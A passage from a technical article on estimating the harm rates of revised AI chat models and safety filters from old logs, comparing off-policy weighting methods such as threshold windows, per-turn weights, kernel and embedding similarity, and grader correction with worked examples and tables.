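| 1% | 45% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 90% | 90% |
| 4% | 49% | 1.0% |

If handoffs and full answers are equally harmful, the best choice is 90%, which gives every record the same weight, but it can be thousands of times smaller if their harm differs. Giving non-matching records a lot of weight therefore requires good evidence, from outside the matching records, that the two actions do about the same amount of harm.

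Estimating $\Delta$ from the same log does not solve the problem when harm is rare. In a log of 1,000 conversations, about 100 are handoffs, and there is a 61% chance that none of them is harmful. The estimated rate is then zero, and so is the calculated $\varepsilon^*$. If one handoff is harmful, the estimated rate is 1% and the calculated $\varepsilon^*$ is 45%, so a grader's decision about a single handoff could move $\varepsilon^*$ from one value to the other.

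*Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2019) shrinks the importance weights in a doubly robust estimate to minimise an upper bound on the mean squared error. The weights multiply prediction errors rather than raw outcomes, so a good predictor reduces the bias that shrinkage causes. When harm is rare, the predictor has to learn the new action's risk from the same few matching records.

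The benchmark $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$ does not depend on the unknown difference. Si and colleagues show that partial weights with $\varepsilon=n^{-k}$ save variance of order $n^{-k-1}$ and add squared bias of order $n^{-2k}$. The saving is certain to outweigh the bias in large logs only if $k$ is greater than 1, but their benchmark uses $k=0.5$, which they recommend for its behaviour in small samples. At that value, the bias shrinks at the same rate as the standard error, so it never becomes negligible by comparison. In the handoff example, the benchmark becomes slightly worse than strict matching above about 200,000 conversations. The best $\varepsilon$ for large logs is proportional to $1/n$, but the constant again depends on the unknown $\Delta$.

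A team can still choose $\varepsilon$ by deciding how much overstatement it will tolerate. Harm rates can't be negative, so the upward bias is at most $\varepsilon h_0$, and the log gives a good estimate of $h_0$. In the example, limiting the overstatement to 0.01 percentage points requires an $\varepsilon$ of at most $0.01/2=0.5\%$. That choice lowers the standard error by about half a percent of its value, so 100,000 conversations would be about as informative as 101,000 under the strict rule.

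## Counting near-threshold cases and partly matching conversations

Generalized compatibility weighting uses the old system's action probabilities to decide how much a non-matching record counts. The structure of a decision can also show which records nearly matched. A filter that refuses requests above a risk score of 0.8 treats scores of 0.79 and 0.81 differently, even if the requests are almost the same. Two conversations of ten decisions each may differ in only one decision. Two methods from medical statistics use this structure to choose which extra records count.

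### A window around the threshold

Si and colleagues designed *bootstrap compatibility windowing* for rules that act when a measurement passes a threshold, such as starting a drug when a CD4 count is 350 or lower. They argue that patients just above and just below the threshold are clinically similar, so a patient with a count of 355 who got the drug anyway still provides information about the rule.

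The same idea applies to a filter that refuses a request when its risk score $s$ is at least $c$. Strict matching counts a refusal only if $s\ge c$ and an answer only if $s<c$. The window extends both conditions past the line, so that a record counts if

$$(a=\text{refuse and } s\ge c-\delta_l)\quad\text{or}\quad(a=\text{answer and } s<c+\delta_u).$$

Inside the window, either decision counts as a match. Each counted record keeps its usual inverse-probability weight.

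Si and colleagues suggest capping each side of the window at 2% to 5% of the measurement's range. They choose the width with the *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples from the log, with replacement, to see how much an estimate varies. For each width $\delta$ on a grid, the procedure calculates the estimate $\hat H_\delta$ in every sample and then the loss

$$L(\delta)=\mathrm{Var}_{\text{boot}}\big(\hat H_\delta\big)+\lambda\,\Big(\mathrm{mean}_{\text{boot}}\big(\hat H_\delta\big)-\hat H\Big)^2,$$

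where $\hat H$ is the strict estimate from the original log. The width with the smallest loss wins. Setting $\lambda=1$ approximates the mean squared error, and setting $\lambda=0$ ignores bias altogether. The loss measures bias against the strict estimate, which is the noisy figure that the window is supposed to improve on. If that figure rests on three or four harms, it is a poor standard for judging anything else.

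The proof that the estimate converges to the true value assumes overlap and a chosen window that shrinks to zero as the log grows. Si and colleagues consider the shrinking window reasonable because the strict estimate is more stable in a large log, so extra records help less. When $\lambda$ is positive, minimising the loss tends to narrow the window as the log grows, since more data reduce the variance but not the bias. When $\lambda=0$, the loss doesn't penalise a wide window.

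The published weights also count the contexts in the window twice. If the old system could take either action there, the expected weight is

$$\mu(\text{refuse}\mid x)\,\frac{1}{\mu(\text{refuse}\mid x)}+\mu(\text{answer}\mid x)\,\frac{1}{\mu(\text{answer}\mid x)}=2,$$

compared with 1 elsewhere, and dividing by the sum of the weights does not remove the imbalance. Halving the weights inside the window does. The estimate then describes a system that follows the new rule outside the window and flips a fair coin inside it.

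The window's gains are small and irregular, and Si and colleagues note that its variance can be higher or lower than that of strict weighting. In their main HIV simulation with 200 patients, the window lowered the average variance by 4%, compared with 20% for generalized compatibility weighting, and raised the effective sample size by less than 1%. It lowered the variance for 89% of the candidate rules with 200 patients but for 66% with 1,000. In the AIDS trial, it lowered the average variance by about 3%.

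In a second simulation, the window did worse than strict weighting at finding the best rule. The candidate rules treated patients whose CD4 count and body weight were both below thresholds, although weight did not affect who benefited.

| Patients | Variance, strict | Variance, window | Typical error in CD4 threshold, strict | Typical error in CD4 threshold, window | Rank correlation with truth, strict | Rank correlation with truth, window |
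|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 897 | 826 | 77 | 92 | 0.402 | 0.380 |
| 500 | 342 | 318 | 63 | 84 | 0.516 | 0.484 |
| 1,000 | 174 | 162 | 42 | 57 | 0.629 | 0.598 |

The window reduced the variance at every sample size, but it located the best CD4 threshold less accurately and ranked the rules less well. Si and colleagues explain that the outcome hardly changed with the weight threshold, and that the window, which adapts to each rule separately, adjusted too much to small fluctuations. Removing the bias penalty had a similar effect in the main simulation, where, with 1,000 patients, the variance fell from 104 to 97 but the rank correlation also fell, from 0.922 to 0.896.

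### A safety filter with a new threshold

Suppose a filter gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1 and refuses at 0.8 or above. The team plans to lower the threshold to 0.7. The band between the two thresholds contains 2% of traffic. Answering a request in the band leads to harm 1% of the time, and refusing it never does. The harm rate in the rest of the traffic, which both versions treat alike, is 0.01%. The two overall rates are

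$$\text{old: }0.98\times0.01\%+0.02\times1\%=0.0298\%,\qquad \text{new: }0.98\times0.01\%=0.0098\%.$$

The old filter was deterministic, so the log has no refusals in the band and there is nothing for strict matching to count there. A window that reaches across the band includes records, but they are all answers, so it counts the behaviour that the new filter would stop. If the window covers the whole band, every record in the log has a weight of 1, and the estimate equals the old filter's harm rate.

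The table also shows the opposite change, where the old filter refused at 0.7 and the new one would refuse at 0.8. The half-band window is the widest the 5% cap allows. Its figures assume that requests and harm are spread evenly across the band.

| Estimate | Threshold lowered to 0.7 | Threshold raised to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of the new filter | 0.0298% − 0.0200% = 0.0098% | 0.0098% + 0.0200% = 0.0298% |
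| Strict, unnormalised | 0.0098% | 0.0098% |
| Strict, normalised | 0.0100% | 0.0100% |
| Window over half the band, normalised | 0.0200% | 0.0099% |
| Window over the whole band, normalised | 0.0298% | 0.0098% |

When the team lowers the threshold, the unnormalised strict estimate is right only because it gives unsupported actions a harm rate of zero and refusals in this example happen to do no harm. The window makes the safer filter look two or three times as harmful as it is. When the team raises the threshold, every method misses about two-thirds of the harm, because the log contains no answers in the band.

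The bootstrap does not reliably detect the problem. In a log of 100,000 requests, it would probably reject the window for the lowered threshold, because the whole-band window moves the estimate by 0.02 percentage points, while the strict estimate's standard error is only 0.003. For the raised threshold, where the error is dangerous, the window and the strict estimate nearly agree and the window has slightly lower variance, so the widest available window has the lowest loss.

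The log contains evidence about the effect of refusing, but at the *old* threshold, where the filter in the original example answered requests scored just below 0.8 and refused those just above. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* uses such records without treating the two actions as interchangeable. Its method averages the old system's probability of each action over a small neighbourhood of each context. Near the old threshold both averages are positive, even though the filter never chose at random. The method uses those records to estimate the difference in outcomes between the actions, then adjusts the old system's average outcome for how often the new system would switch from one action to the other. Social scientists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

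The comparison at the threshold is reasonable if the harm from each action changes smoothly with the score. Extending it to the whole band requires the difference between the actions to be the same in every context. Suppose the harm from answering rises evenly from 0.5% at a score of 0.7 to 1.5% at 0.8, which still averages 1%. The records near 0.8 show a difference of 1.5 points, and applying it to the whole band gives

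$$0.0298\%-0.02\times1.5\%=-0.0002\%,$$

an impossible harm rate. The paper acknowledges that without constant differences the method describes only cases on the old boundary, and suggests that it may still work for marginal changes. Moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.79 would fit that description much better than moving it to 0.7.

### Randomising borderline decisions

A little randomness in the old filter would have restored overlap. If it had refused a random 5% of requests in the band, a log of a million conversations would contain about 1,000 such refusals, each with a weight of 20. The strict estimate for the lower threshold would then be unbiased without any assumption about how harm changes with the score. A window over the band would make the estimate biased again, because it would still count the 19,000 answers. The normalised estimate would be about 0.029%.

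In this example, random refusals would prevent about ten harmful conversations, but they would also turn away about 990 users whom an answer would not have harmed. To evaluate a *higher* threshold, however, the team has to answer requests it would normally refuse. The next table assumes a million conversations, with 20,000 requests in the band and a 1% chance of harm from each answer.

| Share of the band answered at random | Requests answered | Expected harms | Relative error of the band's estimated harm rate |
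|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 71% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 10 | 32% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 20 | 22% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 100 | 10% |

The relative error depends on the number of harms observed, so a more precise estimate requires more harmed users. Reducing the error to 32% takes about ten, whether the harm rate is 1% or 0.1%. Raising the threshold for everyone without a test would cause about 200 extra harms over the same million conversations, and a 5% experiment exposes users to a twentieth of that risk. This may be acceptable for a rude or misleading reply, but not for instructions that could get someone killed. If the team excludes the most dangerous requests from the experiment, the log will still have no support for them. If a grader can judge the harm from the text alone, the team can generate the answers without sending them, and has little reason to expose anyone.

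The random choice should apply to a user or a whole conversation, not to each attempt. If the filter answers each attempt with an independent probability of 5%, someone who resubmits a refused request ten times has about a 40% chance of getting an answer ($1-0.95^{10}$). The logged probability of 5% would then understate that user's chance of getting an answer.

An estimator can also combine a random slice of traffic with boundary records. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* simulated 50,000 cases. The old system chose at random among five actions in about 1% of them and followed a fixed rule in the rest. The paper's method had a smaller mean squared error than an estimator that used only the random slice. However, the simulation built in constant differences between actions, so it did not test that assumption, which is the one most likely to fail for a filter.

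### Counting the decisions that agree

A long conversation can match the new policy on most turns and still get a weight of zero under strict matching. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Stage-Aware Learning for Dynamic Treatments*, call this the "curse of full-matching". They illustrate it with a two-stage trial in which 15% of patients receive the best sequence of treatments and 70% receive a sequence that differs from it in one treatment. They propose counting every patient in proportion to how many treatment decisions agree with the policy being evaluated.

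For a record with $T$ decisions, let $x_{i,t}$ be the context at decision $t$, including everything that happened before it, and let $d_t$ be the new policy's choice. With one outcome $y_i$ for the whole record, the estimator is

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbf 1\{a_{i,t}=d_t(x_{i,t})\}}{\prod_{t=1}^T\mu(a_{i,t}\mid x_{i,t})}\;y_i .$$

The numerator is the share of decisions that agree, whereas the strict estimator uses 1 if all decisions agree and 0 otherwise. The method allows two possible actions at each decision. It assumes consistency, that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome, that there are no hidden causes at any stage, and that both actions have a positive probability at every stage. The outcome is the sum of the rewards earned at each stage.

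Ye and colleagues built the method to *find* a good policy, and it did this well in their simulations. With ten decisions and 5,000 patients, they scored policies on a scale where the best possible policy gets about 1. When the logged treatment matched the best treatment half the time at each stage, their method found policies that scored 0.624, compared with 0.347 for a method based on full matches. When the treatments matched 80% of the time at each stage, full matches were more common and the gap was smaller, with their method scoring 0.686 and the full-match method 0.659.

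Even for finding policies, Ye and colleagues prove that the method recovers the best policy only if, at every stage, the best action remains the best after allowing for the chance of later mistakes and how much they would worsen the outcome. When they applied the method to dexamethasone treatment for COVID-19 patients at University of California hospitals, they used the normalised full-match estimator, rather than the agreement weights, to estimate how long patients would stay in hospital under the resulting policies.

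The agreement weights would have been unsuitable for that purpose. With two possible actions at each stage, the average of $\hat V$ over repeated logs is $2^{T-1}$ times the value of a hybrid policy, which follows the new policy at one randomly chosen stage and flips a fair coin at all the others. For ten stages, the factor is 512. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes this factor, but the estimate still describes the hybrid policy, which agrees with the new policy at an average of 5.5 stages out of ten. Fully matching records receive only 1/512 (0.2%) of the expected total weight.

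#### When the harm follows from the tenth turn

Partial agreement is informative if each decision contributes a little to the outcome, but much less so if one decision determines it. Even in Ye and colleagues' trial illustration, where the best sequence has a reward of 25, the two that differ from it by one treatment have rewards of 23 and 15.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 ten-turn conversations. The old model and both candidate replacements always act alike on the first nine turns. On the tenth, the user asks for a dangerous drug dose. The old model chose at random, with a 10% chance of answering each request, and it answered 100 and refused 900. Five of the answers led to harm, and none of the refusals did. One candidate always answers the request and the other always refuses.

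For the candidate that always answers, the 100 answered conversations agree on all ten turns and have a weight of $1/0.1=10$ each. The 900 refusals agree on nine turns and have a weight of $0.9/0.9=1$. The normalised estimate is

$$\frac{5\times10}{100\times10+900\times1}=\frac{50}{1{,}900}\approx2.6\%.$$

For the candidate that always refuses, the answered conversations agree on nine turns and have a weight of $0.9/0.1=9$, so the estimate is $45/1{,}900\approx2.4\%$.

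| Candidate's action on turn ten | True harm rate | Agreement weights, normalised | Strict weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 5% | 2.6% | 5% |
| Always refuses | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |

The agreement weights make a dangerous model and a harmless one look almost the same. The nine matching turns don't help identify the safer candidate, because the candidates behave identically on them. More turns of small talk before the question would increase the measured agreement without adding evidence about harm.

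Ye and colleagues partly address this with *stage importance scores*, which replace the equal weight of $1/T$ per decision with learned weights that sum to 1. A neural network learns the scores by predicting each patient's total reward from the separate stages. If the network gave the tenth turn a score of 1 and every other turn 0, the estimates in the example would be correct. But the method learns one set of scores for the whole population. In chat logs, the decisive turn may be the second in one conversation and the fortieth in another. Rare harms also provide few examples for learning which turn is decisive. Ye and colleagues suggest individual scores as future work.

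### Weighting each turn by the turns before it

If the log shows *when* each harm occurred, a team can use incomplete matches without rewarding irrelevant agreement. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, introduced an estimator that weights each outcome only by the decisions up to that point. If $y_{i,t}$ is 1 when turn $t$ is harmful, the estimate is

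$$\hat H_{\text{turn}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{t=1}^T\Bigg(\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_{i,k}\mid x_{i,k})}{\mu(a_{i,k}\mid x_{i,k})}\Bigg)y_{i,t}.$$

The model's behavior on turn eight cannot change whether turn three was harmful. With overlap, the ratios for later turns average 1 given everything up to turn three, so leaving them out does not change the expected estimate. Precup and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased if the old policy had a non-zero probability of every action in every context. By contrast, counting partial agreement adds conversations that had already departed from the new policy before the harm occurred.

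In the earlier example, a service decided three times whether to offer a handoff, with a 10% chance each time. Only 100 of 100,000 conversations would match a system that always offers one. Per-turn weighting can use 10,000 conversations with a weight of 10 to estimate harm after the first decision, 1,000 with a weight of 100 after the second, and 100 with a weight of 1,000 after the third. It therefore uses many more conversations than full matching to estimate early harms, but no more for harms on the last turn.

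As written, the formula estimates the average number of harmful turns per conversation. To estimate the share of conversations with any harm, a team can set $y_{i,t}$ to 1 only on the first harmful turn.

Per-turn weights can produce higher variance than whole-sequence weights. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, constructed two-step examples of this, including one where the variance was 0.245 with per-turn weights and 0.12 with whole-sequence weights. Whole-sequence weights give both steps the same weight, and the covariance between the weighted outcomes can then cancel some of the noise. Liu and colleagues prove that per-turn weights cannot have higher variance if the weights and the weighted rewards are positively correlated, which they expect when the new policy favours sequences with high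 rewards. When the outcome is harm, a developer hopes the new model will favour conversations with less of it, so this condition may not hold.

Counting only the first harm avoids this problem. Each conversation then has at most one non-zero outcome, so no covariance arises between turns of the same conversation. Write $\rho_{1:t}$ for the product of the ratios up to turn $t$. Since the later ratios average 1, their squares average at least 1, and

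$$\mathbb E\big[\rho_{1:T}^2\,y_t\big]=\mathbb E\Big[\rho_{1:t}^2\,y_t\;\mathbb E\big[\rho_{t+1:T}^2\mid\text{turns }1\text{ to }t\big]\Big]\ge\mathbb E\big[\rho_{1:t}^2\,y_t\big].$$

Both unnormalised estimates have the same mean, so the per-turn version has an equal or smaller variance.

Late harms remain difficult because the weight for a harm on turn forty still contains forty ratios. Per-turn weighting therefore does not remove the exponential growth in variance, as *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes. Some harms also can't be tied to a single turn. If a user follows a chatbot's advice a week later, any part of the conversation may have influenced them, so the weight has to include the ratio for every turn.

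## Matching responses by similarity of meaning

Two models almost never write the same text, so exact matching leaves few usable records. Matching by a broad class such as "answered in full" groups careful replies with dangerous ones. Several methods instead weight each logged reply by how similar it is in meaning to what the new model would say. This makes far more records usable than exact matching, but it uses the harm label of one reply to estimate the harm of another.

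### Nearby doses

The simplest case is an action measured on a scale, such as a drug dose. If doses vary continuously, two policies practically never choose exactly the same one, so strict matching would reject every record. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Policy Evaluation and Optimization with Continuous Treatments*, replace the test for a match with a *kernel* $K$, a function that gives less weight to a record the further its dose is from the new policy's dose $d(x)$:

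$$\hat H_b=\frac{1}{nb}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{d(x_i)-a_i}{b}\right)\frac{y_i}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the density of the old policy's doses, and the *bandwidth* $b$ sets how close a dose must be to count.

Suppose the old policy spread its doses evenly between 20 and 40 mg, and the new one always gives 30 mg. With a flat kernel and a bandwidth of 2 mg, only the fifth of the records with doses from 28 to 32 mg count, and each has a weight of 5. If harm is lowest at 30 mg and rises by 0.05 percentage points times the square of the distance in milligrams, the estimate is 0.07 points too high on average. A bandwidth of 6 mg uses three times as many records but raises the bias to 0.6 points.

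In general, the bias grows with the square of the bandwidth $b$ and with the curvature of the outcome, while the variance is proportional to $1/(nb)$. The best bandwidth is proportional to $n^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as much data. These results require the distribution of outcomes to change smoothly with the dose.

A kernel can also understate harm at the edge of the old policy's range. If the new policy always gave 40 mg, the highest logged dose, half the window would lie above the logged range, and the estimated harm rate would be about half what it should be. Kallus and Zhou correct for this by cutting off the kernel at the boundary and rescaling it.

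### Shared features and smoothed policies

Replies do not lie on a single scale, so a team needs another way to measure how similar they are. The usual choice is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that describes an item and places similar items close together. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, weight each record by how often the two policies produce its features $e$, instead of how often they take the exact action:

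$$w=\frac{p(e\mid x,\pi)}{p(e\mid x,\mu)}.$$

The old policy then only needs to have produced the same features, not the same actions. In the paper's small example, the new policy takes one of three actions 20% of the time, but the old policy never took it, so that action has no ordinary weight. All three actions can share the same features, so the feature weights still exist. The largest feature weight is 1.5, compared with 4 for the largest ordinary weight.

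The estimate is unbiased if the action has *no direct effect*, meaning that once the context and features are known, the exact action makes no difference to the outcome. Saito and Joachims acknowledge that this assumption is hard to verify. If it fails, the bias depends on how much the outcome differs between actions with the same features, how well the features identify the action, and how much the two policies disagree. Adding features reduces the bias but increases the variance, so Saito and Joachims suggest deliberately dropping some. If the only feature is whether the model refused, the method becomes the estimate for classes of replies, which uses the harm rate of the old model's answers.

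Choosing good features by hand is difficult. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes them from the intermediate outputs of a model trained to predict the outcome. When the outcome is harm, this predictor has to be trained on the earlier AI model's log. If the earlier model rarely gave a wrong dose, the learned features may not distinguish a wrong dose from a right one.

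Sachdeva, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Policy Convolution*, smooth both policies before dividing one by the other, replacing each action's probability with an average over similar actions. The analyst can smooth the two policies by different amounts. They illustrate the trade-off with four actions worth 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. The old policy averages 13 points and the new one 17. The table gives results from repeated logs of ten records.

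| Smoothing | Average estimate | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Within two pairs of similar actions | 14.8 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 13.4 |
| Across all four actions | 13 | 16 | 2.6 | 18.6 |

Smoothing across all four actions makes every weight equal to 1, so the estimate is just the old policy's average. Pairing is best with ten records, but its bias does not shrink as the log grows, so with 100 records its mean squared error would be about 5.5, compared with 4.8 without smoothing.

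### Weighting by similar sentences

Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, apply the idea to generated text. In their setting, a policy chooses a prompt for each user, a fixed language model turns it into a sentence, and the user responds, for example by clicking. Ordinary weights would compare how often the two policies choose the logged prompt. Kiyohara and colleagues compare how often the policies lead to sentences *near* the logged sentence $s$:

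$$w(s,x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[K(s,s')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\big[K(s,s')\big]}.$$

A team could calculate the same ratio for two chat models by sampling from both. If 4 of 100 fresh replies from the old model fall within a flat kernel's range of the logged reply, and 12 of 100 from the new model do, the weight is about 3. The calculation needs no token probabilities, but the team must be able to run both models.

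The method replaces overlap with a weaker condition, *similar sentence support*, which requires that the old policy could produce a sentence in every neighbourhood where the new policy can. The kernel determines how much this condition guarantees. A Gaussian kernel is positive at every distance, so the condition always holds, even if the old policy's nearest sentence is about something else.

Most of the bias comes from differences within a neighbourhood. If a neighbourhood contains both safe and harmful replies, and the new model produces a larger share of harmful ones than the earlier model did, the estimate does not reflect that change. Narrowing the bandwidth reduces this bias but increases the variance.

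Kiyohara and colleagues built the method to improve prompts, not to measure harm. It estimates which way to adjust the prompt policy, which can be useful even when the estimated level of the outcome is wrong. Their largest test used 50,000 logged film descriptions and 1,000 candidate prompts, with rewards simulated by a model trained on film ratings. The prompts it learned improved the reward about five times as much as those from competing methods. The test did not measure how accurately the weights estimate a policy's value. It also used the same language model throughout, whereas a revised chat model writes different sentences in response to the same prompt.

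### Correcting a grader with labels from similar responses

OTROPE, the method of Xiang and colleagues, does estimate a new model's average outcome. It starts from $n$ responses by the old model with human labels, and $N$ responses by the new model without them. An automatic grader scores both sets. Let $z_i$ be an old prompt and response, $\tilde z_j$ a new prompt and response, $y_i$ the human label and $\hat g$ the grader's score. The estimate is

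$$\hat H=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big(y_i-\hat g(z_i)\big).$$

As in the doubly robust estimate, the second term corrects the first, here using the grader's errors on old responses.

The weights come from *optimal transport*, which finds how to move one set of points onto another with the least total movement. OTROPE embeds every prompt–response pair as a point and chooses non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that minimise the movement needed to match the weighted old points to the new ones. The exact solution assigns each of the $N$ new responses' share of the weight, $1/N$, to the nearest labelled old response, so an old response's weight is the proportion of new responses for which it is the nearest. In practice, Xiang and colleagues add a smoothing term, which spreads each share over several neighbours and makes the calculation more stable.

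Suppose a team has ten new responses, and the grader marks one of them harmful. The team also has three labelled old responses.

| Old response | Human label | Grader's label | Grader's error | New responses closest to it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmless | Harmless | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| B | Harmful | Harmless | +1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| C | Harmless | Harmful | −1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The grader's rate is 10% and the correction is $0.3-0.1=0.2$, so the estimate is 30%. In effect, the method assumes that the grader missed harm in the three new responses that resemble B.

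#### Why probability ratios fail here

Long responses often have near-zero probability ratios, which leave the grader's error almost uncorrected, as in the earlier simulation. Xiang and colleagues prove that such ratios also give the doubly robust estimate a high variance. The average ratio in a log has an expected value of 1, so if it is below 0.1 in 95% of logs, it must average at least 18 in the other 5%, where the estimate overcorrects the grader's error by a wide margin.

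Transport weights avoid this failure because they always add up to 1. For the same reason, they don't show when the old and new responses have nothing in common, since every new response has a nearest old one, however far away.

#### Assumptions and convergence rate

The proof that OTROPE converges to the true value requires overlap in the embedding space, meaning that the old model could produce a response arbitrarily close to any response from the new model. It also requires the grader's expected error to depend only on the embedding and to change smoothly with it. Specifically, the expected error must be *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning there is a constant $L$ such that the expected errors at any two points $u$ and $v$ differ by at most $L\lVert u-v\rVert$.

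To show how fast the estimate converges, Xiang and colleagues further assume that the old model put enough probability near every new response. With an embedding of $d$ dimensions and an *intrinsic dimension* of $d_0$, which describes how many dimensions the responses effectively fill, the error is then at most of order

$$N^{-1/2}+n^{-1/d_0}+N^{-1/d}.$$

They estimate $d_0$ at 24 to 29 on their real datasets. At $d_0=24$, doubling the number of labels reduces the middle term by only 3%, and halving the term would take about 17 million times as many labels. The actual error can fall faster than this upper limit, but the theory guarantees little for a log of realistic size. The estimate is also accurate if the grader's largest error anywhere is small, for any non-negative weights that add up to 1.

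In a simulation with 1,000 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled points, OTROPE had an average error of 0.24 when the shift between the models was small, compared with 0.96 for the doubly robust estimate. For the largest shift, its error rose to 6.2, so it also failed once the overlap was gone. The simulation also favoured the method, because the embedding contained the prompt variable and the one combination of the response's five dimensions that affected the outcome, which nobody can supply in advance for real text.

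### Results on human preferences

Xiang and colleagues then tested the method on two collections of human preferences, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. The outcome was the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the model's response to an opponent's. On Chatbot Arena, the labelled responses came from Koala 13B, and the target was GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo. On RewardBench 2, they came from Llama and Qwen models, and the target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, alone or mixed with human-written responses. The grader combined five language models, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The table gives average absolute errors in win rate, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

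| Method | RewardBench 2, mixed | RewardBench 2, Claude | Arena, GPT-4 | Arena, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability ratios alone | 0.263 | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust, estimated ratios | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Grader plus average error on old responses | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| The same, with a tuned weight on the grader | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.301 | 0.196 |
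| OTROPE | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only grader | 0.164 | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.228 |
| *True win rate* | *0.870* | *0.843* | *0.755* | *0.607* |

OTROPE had the smallest error in every column, and did so again when the five graders' outputs were combined by vote instead of by a trained method. But its advantage for Claude is uncertain, because its average error was only 0.022 below that of the doubly robust estimate, while its error had a standard deviation of 0.077 across ten repetitions. Each repetition also drew 1,400 of the same 1,408 labelled responses, so the repetitions provide little evidence of how the method would do on new data.

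Token probabilities were unavailable, so Xiang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old responses from new ones and estimated the baselines' ratios from its output. A developer with exact probabilities for both models might get better or worse results from the baselines than those rows show.

Xiang and colleagues checked overlap by dividing each new response's distance to the nearest old response by its distance to the nearest other new response. The ratio was 0.98 on Chatbot Arena, which suggests good coverage. On RewardBench 2 it was nearly 6, and over 94% of new responses were more than twice as far from the nearest old response as from the nearest other new one. OTROPE's errors were also larger on RewardBench 2. Any team using the method should calculate this ratio, because poor coverage can't be detected from the weights alone.

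The choice of embedding affected the error in ways that are hard to predict. Compressing the embeddings from 128 numbers to 64 raised the error for GPT-3.5 from 0.010 to 0.076, barely better than the 0.080 obtained using the grader's unweighted average error. Replacing the semantic embedding with counts of words and word pairs reduced the error in three of four Arena settings. The results therefore do not establish that the method works because it matches responses by meaning.

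They also concern outcomes far more common than harm. The smallest error in the table, one percentage point, is ten times a harm rate of 0.1%.

### Does harm change smoothly with meaning?

Changing a single word can make an answer harmful, although people's preference between two similar answers may well change gradually. Patients with arthritis take the drug methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. Two answers that differ only in saying "weekly" or "daily" would probably have almost the same embedding. A missing "not", a misplaced decimal point or a missing warning can also make an answer harmful while barely changing its embedding.

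If such a pair lies 0.05 apart and one answer is harmful while the other is not, $L$ must be at least $1/0.05=20$. In theory, the error of the correction is at most $L$ times the average distance between matched responses. On Chatbot Arena, a typical new response was 0.86 from the nearest old one, so with $L=20$ the limit is about 17, which is useless for a rate between 0 and 1. Limiting the error to 0.1 percentage points would require an $L$ of about 0.001.

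#### Why the grader's errors may be smoother

OTROPE needs smoothness only in the grader's errors, a weaker requirement than smoothness in harm. If the grader correctly scores "daily" as dangerous and "weekly" as safe, its error is zero for both answers, although the harm jumps from 0 to 1. Xiang and colleagues compared the methods on the mixed RewardBench 2 target with 1,600 labels and a vote among the graders. Applying the transport weights directly to the human labels gave an error of 0.258, the graders alone gave 0.296, and the combination gave 0.066.

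A hypothetical example shows how far matching by meaning helps estimate harm rates. Suppose the old model gives a dangerous dose in 1% of its answers about medicines and the new model does so in 3%, and the embeddings don't distinguish dangerous answers from safe ones. The grader never flags a safe answer, but it may miss dangerous doses.

| Dangerous answers the grader catches | Grader alone | Reweighted human labels | Grader plus correction | True rate |
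|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for both models | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| 80% for both models | 2.4% | 1% | 2.6% | 3% |
| None for either model | 0% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| 80% for the old model, 20% for the new | 0.6% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |

Reweighting the labels reproduces the old model's 1% because similarity gives no information about the dose. The correction does much better if the grader catches most dangerous answers. When it catches the same share $s$ for both models, the error is

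$$(1-s)(h_0-h_1),$$

where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the old and new harm rates. This is the same bias as from partial weights with $\varepsilon=1-s$. A grader that misses a fifth of the harm therefore hides a fifth of the change between the models.

The last row is worse than using the old labels alone. This could happen if the new model writes more fluently and its mistakes are harder to spot. The labelled old responses contain mostly mistakes that the grader can detect, so they provide little information about the mistakes it will miss in the new model. A grader that itself relies on overall similarity creates a related problem, because its errors will tend to occur where one word separates a safe answer from a harmful one.

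### A check with close pairs

A team can test the assumption that responses with similar meanings have the same label by looking for similar pairs with opposite labels. When harmful responses are rare, a random sample will contain few such pairs, so the team should start from responses that people have labelled harmful.

1. For each harmful response, find the nearest harmless response to the same or a similar request.
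2. Make a second pair by editing the harmful response as little as possible until it is safe, for example by correcting the dose or adding the warning.
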